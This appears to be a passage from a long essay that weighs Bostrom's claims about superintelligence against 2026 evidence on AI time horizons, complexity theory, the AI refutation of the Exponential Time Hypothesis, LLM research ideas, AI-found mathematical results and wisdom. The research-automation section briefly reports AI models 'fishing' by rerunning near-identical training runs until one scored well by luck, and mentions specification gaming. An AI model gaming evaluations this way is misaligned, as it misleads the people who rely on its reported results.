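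METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes continued exponential gains on some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

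The chain seems to break much sooner in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November, uses OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI. It estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These times are 33 and 41 times shorter than those projected from benchmark scores. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while insiders can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a gap of three or four times. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

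Sixteen hours is only two working days, and people routinely finish projects that take years. So people are still better than AI systems at long chains of steps that a computer can't check, but AI systems have already produced proofs millions of lines long when a computer could check the steps.

People can also make fewer mistakes by taking more time. Someone who gets 1% of steps wrong could do every step three times and go with the majority. If the mistakes were independent, the error rate would fall to about 0.03%, and the chance of completing 500 steps would rise from 0.7% to 86%. This turns a gap in reliability into a threefold gap in time, which is much easier to close. But repetition won't help someone who has misunderstood the problem, because they will make the same mistake all three times.

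### Holding a problem in one mind

Some problems are hard because their parts have to be considered together. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of factors whose effects depend on one another. For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but by an amount that depends on the flavour, and the effect of flavour may depend on the icing. Performance dropped sharply between three factors and four, and with five, people did no better than chance.

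A patient person could try to get round this limit with pencil and paper, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a disease depends on some combination of 100 factors, and a researcher who works eight hours every day can check one combination a minute. Checking every set of three would take less than a year. Every set of four would take 22 years, and every set of five about 430. A mind that could see five factors at a glance would have an advantage that no individual could match in a lifetime.

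Experts get around the limit more effectively by learning larger units. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put back about 16 pieces correctly from memory, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did hardly any better. The master could hold no more units in memory than the beginner, but had learned patterns that each included several pieces. With enough practice, people may therefore be able to grasp a problem that once looked too big, if it contains patterns.

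Hanson replies that individual limits matter much less than they seem to, because groups of people already understand things that no member does. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in hundreds of papers totaling well over 10,000 pages, and few if any of them knew the whole argument in detail.

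Daniel Gorenstein, who led the work on that proof, announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one of its cases was not. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, in more than a thousand pages. A single mind that held the whole proof might have noticed the gap sooner.

A simpler example shows when a problem can't be divided among people. A lamp is on whenever an odd number of ten switches are up. If ten people know this rule and each can see one switch, they can easily work out whether the lamp is on. The first passes on "odd" or "even", and each of the others changes the message if their own switch is up. But if nobody knows the rule, someone who records the lamp and only nine of the switches, while the tenth moves at random, will never see a pattern. To discover the rule, someone has to consider all ten switches together.

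Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for systems that people already know how to divide, such as an aircraft or a planned proof, and weaker for discovering how something works. Even then, the observers could pool their records in one table and search it, so a group fails only if nobody thinks to look at all the switches or the table is too big to search in time.

### Better methods

Bostrom's 1998 claim also covered the "superior heuristics and conceptual tools" that extra processing power would bring. In 2009 he added that machines may have better architectures and learning algorithms, which he called "qualitative" advantages. He thought these were harder to predict than advantages in speed and memory but might matter more.

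Sorting a list shows how a better method can save more time than a faster computer. Putting a million names in order by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting small groups and then merging them takes about 20 million. A computer that used the merging method would finish in one twenty-fifth of the time needed by a computer that ran a thousand times faster but compared every pair.

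Human expertise works in a similar way. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, beginners tend to reason carefully through the options but often do poorly because they don't know what is relevant. Experts have learned mental representations that pick out the few important cues, so they often recognise the right action at once. The paper argues that a superintelligence would probably depend on such representations too, since it couldn't work through every possibility by brute force either.

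A better method may also help its owner find the next one. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, think spending and other inputs explain much of it.

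Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain didn't reach the finished models. One good new tool might also double the pace once, so a single doubling isn't yet evidence that each improvement leads to a larger one.

### What speed cannot buy

Computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require, gives a reason to doubt that more processing power always lets a computer solve much larger problems. The gain depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem, n. The table shows the largest problem a faster computer could solve in the time the original took to solve one of size 100.

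| Work grows as | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| n² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 126 | 152 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |

If the work needed to solve a problem of size n grows as n³, a thousandfold speed-up makes the largest problem solvable in a given time ten times bigger. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, the same speed-up adds only about ten to n, because each extra unit doubles the work and 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. On such a problem, a mind a million times faster than a person would look only slightly better.

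Some of these limits are permanent. In 1998, Michael Nielsen gave the example of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which provably has no efficient method of solution, so no mind can find one, however intelligent it is. He compared this limit to the rule that nothing travels faster than light.

His argument is sound but covers less than it seems to. Nielsen conceded that constraints of this sort are arguably not very interesting, and pointed out that computer scientists had settled almost none of the major questions about which problems are hard. Proofs of hardness are also usually about the worst cases. Engineers regularly solve logic problems with millions of variables, because the ones that come up in practice tend to have structure that makes them easier to solve. For many purposes, a nearly optimal answer is also good enough.

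For most problems that look exponential, nobody has such a proof. Researchers assume they are hard because no one has found a fast method, and a new method can move a problem to a different row of the table. Moving from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ raises the solvable size from 100 to about 259 on the same computer, which is a bigger gain than a millionfold faster computer would give.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

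The best-known assumption of this kind was disproved in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of the choices. Someone planning a party might have the condition "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". With n possible guests, there are 2ⁿ guest lists to try. Cleverer methods had already cut the work to about 1.307ⁿ steps.

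In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements must stop somewhere. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant ε above zero for which no method can solve 3-SAT in

2^(εn)

steps. In other words, however clever the method, there is a floor above 1 for the number that each extra variable multiplies the work by. Researchers used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems must be hard too.

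The hypothesis is false. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), an OpenAI model produced a refutation on 16 October, and a check in Lean finished the next day. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found the core of another refutation on the same date, without human input. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm does more than the refutation requires, because it finds the exact number of solutions, not just whether one exists.

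Brunner and Demaine's group at MIT gives the new running time as

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain. The "O" hides a constant factor. The exponent per variable, log log n / √(log n), shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the new method eventually beats any fixed ε. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The old method's exponent is about 0.39 at every size.

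*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before the new method overtakes the best older ones. For Anthropic's original version, the threshold is roughly 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. Majdoddin, working with Claude models, reduced the exponent to 8.6 billion within days of the announcement. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could even write down a problem of either size. He also proved, using a simplified estimate of the computation required, that no algorithm in the family he studied can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

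Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the 1999 hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under a weaker assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. That assumption rules out only running times of 2 to the power n^(1−ε) or better, which the new algorithms don't achieve. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the result also leaves P versus NP open, because the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

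Even so, the new method quickly led to others. Cluster Editing is the problem of sorting a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or removing at most k links. Two researchers had conjectured that it can be solved by a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in k, and others had shown that no such method exists if the 1999 hypothesis holds. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing, and the conjecture is true.

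This kind of transfer has limits. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems that the new algorithms aren't known to speed up, mostly because their solutions have to form a connected network. The natural way to express that condition as a logic problem takes about n log n variables instead of n, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the speedup.

The episode supports Bostrom's expectation that machines will find methods that people have missed. Specialists had known about the problem for 27 years, and two companies' models solved it on the same day. The episode also shows that a change in the exponent can make very little difference to what anyone can do. People can also learn the new method. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to lead the group that will check and explain OpenAI's proof. A better method is a lasting advantage only if its owner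 keeps it secret, others can't learn it, or the next one arrives before others catch up.

### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) argues that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could easily have worked out from the basic laws of physics, even if everything obeys those laws. One of its examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out tens of billions of times a second. A sugar molecule could in theory flip into its mirror image in the same way, but it is so much bigger that it never does, which is why chemists can treat left-handed and right-handed sugars as different substances.

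This is very similar to Bostrom's practical claim. The laws of physics allow the molecule to flip, and people could in principle simulate a superintelligence, but both would take too long to matter. Anderson ended with a supposed exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald said that the rich are different and Ernest Hemingway replied that they have more money. Anderson's examples show that a difference of amount can become a difference in kind in matter. Whether this also happens in minds is a separate question, on which language models offer some evidence.

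In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and smaller ones lack. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while the largest got about 80% of sums right. The jump was hard to predict from the smaller models' results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a mark only if all are right. If the chance of getting each digit right increases steadily from 50% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 59%. This is the earlier formula for long chains, with k = 5. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became smooth. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules.

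Time horizons have a similar weakness. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The same progress can also look steady or explosive depending on the scale. About five points on Epoch AI's index of ability correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

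Genewein and colleagues leave open how ability will grow with computing power. If each equal step in ability takes exponentially more computing power, even tenfold growth in effective compute every year would bring only steady progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to computing power, the same growth would bring exponential progress.

The choice of score isn't always arbitrary, though. A sum with four correct digits out of five is wrong, and an accountant can't use it. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the underlying skill improves gradually, but someone who needs the whole answer still goes from almost never getting it to usually getting it.

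Some jumps also remain under scores that change continuously. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found this in 2024 when they compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they began to improve.

A much smaller experiment shows that a sudden jump in performance can follow a gradual change in method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly began to get the new ones right. The researchers examined its inner workings and found that it had learned a general method based on trigonometry. This method had been forming alongside the memorised answers long before the network's score on new examples rose. The network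 had switched from recalling answers to calculating them, without becoming bigger or faster.

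## Scientific creativity

Bostrom listed scientific creativity first among the three abilities he named in 1998. A fast enough machine, or enough copies of one, could produce and test far more ideas than any scientist. Whether its ideas would also be better depends on where good ideas come from. According to one psychological theory, the number of ideas produced matters a great deal.

### Variation and selection

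In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works like evolution, in that people produce many ideas, test them and keep the few that pass. He called the variation among these ideas "blind", meaning that thinkers can't tell in advance which will succeed, though it needn't be random. A chemist, for example, may have good reasons for trying each of twenty catalysts and still not know which one will work.

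Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, turned this into a theory of scientific and artistic careers. If nobody can see success coming, each work has about the same chance p of becoming a hit, and

expected hits = p × total output

Simonton's equal-odds rule predicts that the people with the most successes also have the most failures, and that they do their best work in the years when they produce the most. His 1977 study of ten classical composers fitted the rule, since the proportion of major works showed no consistent trend with age.

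A machine that had a thousand times as many ideas would have a thousand times as many hits if p stayed the same. Among people, though, p varies. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues analysed the careers of thousands of scientists and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their publications, as Simonton would expect. But scientists also differed in a stable factor, called Q, that raised or lowered the impact of everything they published.

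Someone trying to solve a single problem needs one very good idea, and has to recognise it. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a judge picks the most promising of n. If the judge's scores have a correlation r with real quality, the chosen idea should be better than average by

gain = r × eₙ

standard deviations. As with embryos, eₙ is how far the best of n should lie above the average.

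| Number of ideas | Perfect judge (r = 1) | Fair judge (r = 0.5) | Poor judge (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 4,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.49 |

A fair judge with ten ideas to choose from does better than a poor judge with a million.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought that creative ideas differ in type as well as quality. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work she distinguished three ways of having them:

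- combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system
- exploring a framework, as a chess player does who looks for new openings within the rules
- transforming the framework itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before

Her best-known example of transformation is August Kekulé's proposal in the 1860s that benzene is a ring. Until then, chemists had thought of carbon compounds as chains. A chemist whose rules allow only chains will never propose a ring, however many attempts they make.

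The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins replied in 2006 that people can vary frameworks too. Transformation is then exploration in a larger space of possible frameworks, and enough attempts might achieve it. Wiggins's argument seems right, but a new framework is harder to judge than a new idea within an existing one. Chemists can test a new compound in an afternoon, but they may need to work with a new framework for years to find out whether it is any good.

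### Four thousand ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tried the simplest way of using quantity by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. They listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and told the model not to repeat them, but only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, and each new batch contained fewer new ideas than the last. By the formula, a perfect judge choosing from 200 ideas instead of 4,000 gains about a quarter less.

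Judging the ideas was a bigger problem. When Si and colleagues asked models to tell the best quarter of the ideas from the worst quarter, the most accurate model was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People could hardly do it either, since two halves of the human reviewers agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

Reviewers nevertheless rated the AI's selected ideas as more novel than those of 49 human experts. The experts probably did not submit their best ideas, since most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts ranked theirs at about the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on.

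A year later, the same team tested the ideas in practice in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). Forty-three researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. Other researchers then reviewed each finished project, also without knowing its source.

| Average score out of 10 | AI idea, as written | AI idea, carried out | Expert idea, as written | Expert idea, carried out |
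|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

With so few projects, the experts' lead at the end could be chance. The much larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is harder to attribute to chance, and may be partly due to how those ideas were chosen. Picking from a large pool by appearance favours ideas that look better than they are, and nobody had filtered the experts' ideas this way.

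Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced it. The difficulty of judging untested ideas is less likely to have gone away.

### Rivers, weavers and thieves

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that when one model repeats itself, asking several may add little variety. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

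*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original measurements exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, about 0.1, as a reference point. But two answers to the same question resemble each other even when their ideas differ. An answer comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief typically score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some sameness remains.

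There was also no comparison with human writers. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd of writers might do much the same.

Rare answers matter most for creativity. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5%, but also glaciers, candles and calligraphers, each in 2% to 3%. An idea that appears in 2% of answers has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Making more attempts therefore does help, although much of this variety came from five models that answered with lists of metaphors. Asking for something startling or less obvious cut the most common idea's share of the answers that expressed a clear idea from 48% to about 35%, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

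Models' research ideas may also be narrow in the kind of contribution they propose. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified the earlier papers that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the published papers. People more often explained something, measured something or found a hidden failure.

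In Boden's terms, the models relied heavily on combination. But they were told to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which makes answers that combine those papers more likely. The comparison is also between a model's first proposal and human ideas that had survived months of work and peer review.

### What was new in the mathematics of 2026

Ten thousand agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from insight. Other results from 2026 are easier to assess because the mathematics limits what search could have achieved.

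The oldest of these problems dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that with a square grid of the right scale the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The Decoder reported in May, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

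The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no computer, however fast, could have settled it by trying out arrangements. The model needed a way to construct ever larger arrangements and a proof that they beat Erdős's bound. It used algebraic number theory, which extends the arithmetic behind Erdős's own grid. The tools were old, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem in eighty years.

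The Jacobian conjecture looks more like a problem for search, because a single example can refute it. It concerns maps built from polynomials. For instance, the map

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

has an inverse of the same type, (x, y) → (x − y², y). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches small regions, and here it equals 1 everywhere. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero, the map has a polynomial inverse. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

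Anyone can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by computing the map's Jacobian determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that checking the counterexample is extremely quick but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to seven, have 360 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² possibilities. The search must have relied on some idea that ruled out nearly all of them.

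The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting used in quantum mechanics, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. When a globe spins, for example, each point on its axis stays on the axis. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators with no such subspace, but only in more general spaces, and Enflo's paper ran to about 100 pages.

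On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, the paper is five pages long and proof checkers accepted a formal version. A program cannot find an operator on an infinite-dimensional space by listing candidates. The new part is the construction, and mathematicians have had only days to see whether it is useful elsewhere.

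A smaller result gives a direct comparison between more search and a better model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* describes work by Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania. Scientists who test thousands of hypotheses at once often use a procedure from 1995 to limit false alarms. Experts had long assumed that it also works for a common type of correlated data. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro constructed a case in which the rate of false alarms is 0.104, above the procedure's limit of 0.1. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had failed after about 20 hours with several agents. Dobriban thought the solution combined known methods in an unusual way and was "not especially surprising".

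OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts comes closest to Simonton's picture of creativity, since it came mostly from single attempts at thousands of problems, about 9% of which succeeded. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code that a proof checker can test. People have to read the other 400 or so. Genewein and colleagues imagine a future in which almost anyone could generate such a batch for a few dollars. Papers without checkable code would still take mathematicians as long to read as they do now.

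### Research without a clear target

A proof checker can verify mathematical proofs almost perfectly, but few other sciences have such a reliable test. AI research falls in between, since researchers can measure whether a new method helps, but the measurements are noisy.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down and achieved 15% in equal time. Epoch AI's full report puts Fable at 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

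Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by luck, a practice labeled "fishing" in Fable's notes. This is variation and selection with a poor way of judging the results, so extra attempts raised the scores without improving the method.

The test may understate the models' ability to have ideas, because part of the difficulty was in carrying them out. Newer models that had probably learned the human method in training still didn't match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. On the other hand, the test required only an idea that was new to the model. Boden distinguished this from having an idea that no one has had before, which is harder.

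Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a broader task. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

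The papers' main weakness doesn't seem to have been a lack of originality. The reviewers gave originality 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 for the other, and neither paper scored higher on anything else. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, the reviewers found the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers found serious weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design.

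Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred. The agents could come up with good ideas but were bad at telling which ones deserved more work.

AI models do better when the target is a number they can measure precisely. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, with each entry timed over 200 runs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training, while Fable introduced changes of its own.

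### Choosing problems and forming concepts

People had already posed the questions that all the mathematical results above answered. Erdős is famous both for his proofs and for asking questions that kept other mathematicians busy for decades. Bostrom never explained what "scientific creativity" covers, but since his standard is the best human brains, it would be odd to leave out asking good questions, which the best scientists are known for.

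AI companies still leave most high-level research planning to people. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by stage of research and found that their use grew across the stages between January and August, but that they were still rarely used for high-level planning. The agents may be bad at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an agent choose its own research questions, and its choices depended heavily on the instructions. When the instructions specified computer science and limited the agent's storage and running time, 7 of 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage or similar constraints, as if the agent had drawn them from its own working conditions. One run repeated seven candidates from the previous run, which the agent couldn't see. When the instructions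 no longer specified a field and included a hint about problems in society, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems. Other instructions changed too, so these weren't controlled experiments. In the final version, AI reviewers rated all five papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than a main conference.

Delegating problems to AI may also make people worse at choosing which problems to work on. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites a warning from Tao that AI flattens a field's "difficulty profile". Mathematicians learn which questions are deep partly by finding out which ones are hard to solve. If a model answers easy and hard questions alike after one prompt, they lose that signal.

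The history of algebra shows how solving a problem differs from forming a concept. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois used the idea of a group to explain which equations have such a formula and which don't. Groups now appear throughout mathematics and physics, in questions unrelated to solving equations. Galois's idea is an example of what Boden meant by a transformation, and a machine could settle hundreds of questions like Abel's without forming a concept of that kind.

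Models are probably far better than the best mathematicians at solving precisely stated problems. In six months, AI did much of the work that resolved nearly a third of the 100 most-discussed open problems, across many branches of mathematics, and no individual has ever done anything comparable. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on most of the problems it tried in October, but any human mathematician would have failed on a far larger share. Models are probably also far better than the best researchers at solving such problems in theoretical computer science, where they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

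Bostrom's definition applies to whole fields, though, and mathematics includes deciding what to study and inventing the concepts needed to study it. There is no good evidence yet that models exceed the best people at either, so his standard isn't clearly met in any complete field. Models are further from it in experimental science and open-ended AI research.

The lack of evidence that models have formed new concepts is a weak reason to think they can't. This year's proofs may contain new concepts that nobody has recognised. Recognition can take years. Galois's main paper on equations wasn't published until 1846, 14 years after he died.

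## Wisdom and social skill

The other two abilities Bostrom named, general wisdom and social skill, are harder to test than scientific creativity. No program can check whether someone gave good advice about a family quarrel. The results may take years to appear, and the adviser may never hear about them. Bostrom defined neither ability, but psychologists have tried for decades to define wisdom.

### What psychologists mean by wisdom

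Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin treated wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory adds a moral aim. In his view, wise people use their knowledge for the common good, balancing their own interests against other people's and the short term against the long term. Igor Grossmann concentrates on how wise people reason. In his model, they know the limits of their knowledge, look for other viewpoints, combine them, and expect circumstances to change.

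*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), which Grossmann co-wrote, treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. Some strategies deal with the problem itself and are often rules of thumb, such as "put family first" or "avoid the worst case". Metacognitive strategies manage these rules by helping a person notice missing information, choose between conflicting rules, and stop when a rule is about to produce a silly result.

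One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows most" are both sensible rules, and Daphne is wise because she sees which one fits the case.

Johnson and colleagues thought that AI systems were much worse at managing rules than at following them, and that they often made up an answer when the right response was "I don't know". Models have improved a lot since then, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still answered serious criticism with caveats.

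Psychologists disagree about whether wisdom includes good motives, and this affects how to read Bostrom's definition. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) repeats the definition almost word for word, including "general wisdom", and then describes a possible superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Sternberg would not call that machine wise, so Bostrom must have meant only the reasoning side of wisdom, which includes judging what will happen and what will work, but not caring about the common good.

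### Which parts more thinking improves

Johnson and colleagues list seven features that can make a problem intractable. They don't sort these by how much a faster mind would gain, but the differences are large:

| Feature | Example | What more thinking could do |
|---|---|---|
| Too much to compute | Planning 1,000 deliveries | A lot with a better method, little with speed alone |
| No full list of outcomes | How people will use a new invention | List more of the possibilities, but never all |
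| Far outside past experience | The first outbreak of a new disease | Find useful comparisons |
| Chaotic | Next month's weather | Very little without better measurements |
| Changing rules | Prices after a revolution | Very little without new data |
| Changes the person who chooses | Having a first child | Draw on other parents' accounts |
| Values with no common scale | A better job or time with a sick parent | Make the choice clearer, but not settle it |

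A fast mind would be good at imagining what could go wrong. Another example in the paper is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and works out why. A machine could quickly do this for thousands of defeats, but it would still need someone to tell it which defeats were plausible, or a record of past elections to learn from.

Having a child is different because parenthood changes what people want. An AI can read far more accounts of parenthood than any person could, but the accounts disagree, and nobody knows in advance which one a particular couple's experience will resemble.

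People also learn which of their rules are bad by living with the consequences. Someone who advises a couple to stay together may need ten years to find out whether the advice was good, and a mind that thinks a thousand times faster would have to wait just as long. But an AI could learn from far more cases than a counsellor, who might see 2,000 clients in a career. If a million people told an AI how its advice had turned out a year later, it could learn more about the effects of advice over one year than any counsellor ever has. Those reports would not cover effects that take twenty years to appear, and people who were unhappy with the advice might never report back.

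### Better reasoning about ethics

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would also think better about ethics, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". If moral questions have correct answers that people reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a mind that does both better should answer more of them correctly. He thought the same was true of policy and long-term planning. People could hand over many hard questions to a superintelligence, including what to aim for. They could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had more intelligence, better memories and a very long time to think.

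This is an ingenious way around the problem of values with no common scale, because it replaces a moral question with a factual one about what people would conclude. But people might reach different conclusions however long they thought, and someone would have to decide whose to use. Johnson and colleagues raise the same difficulty about giving AI the "right" values. They also point out that values have changed a great deal even in recent history, so a machine built around today's values could delay moral progress. They would prefer to teach AI good strategies, such as leaning towards inaction when an action would be harmful by any of several conflicting standards.
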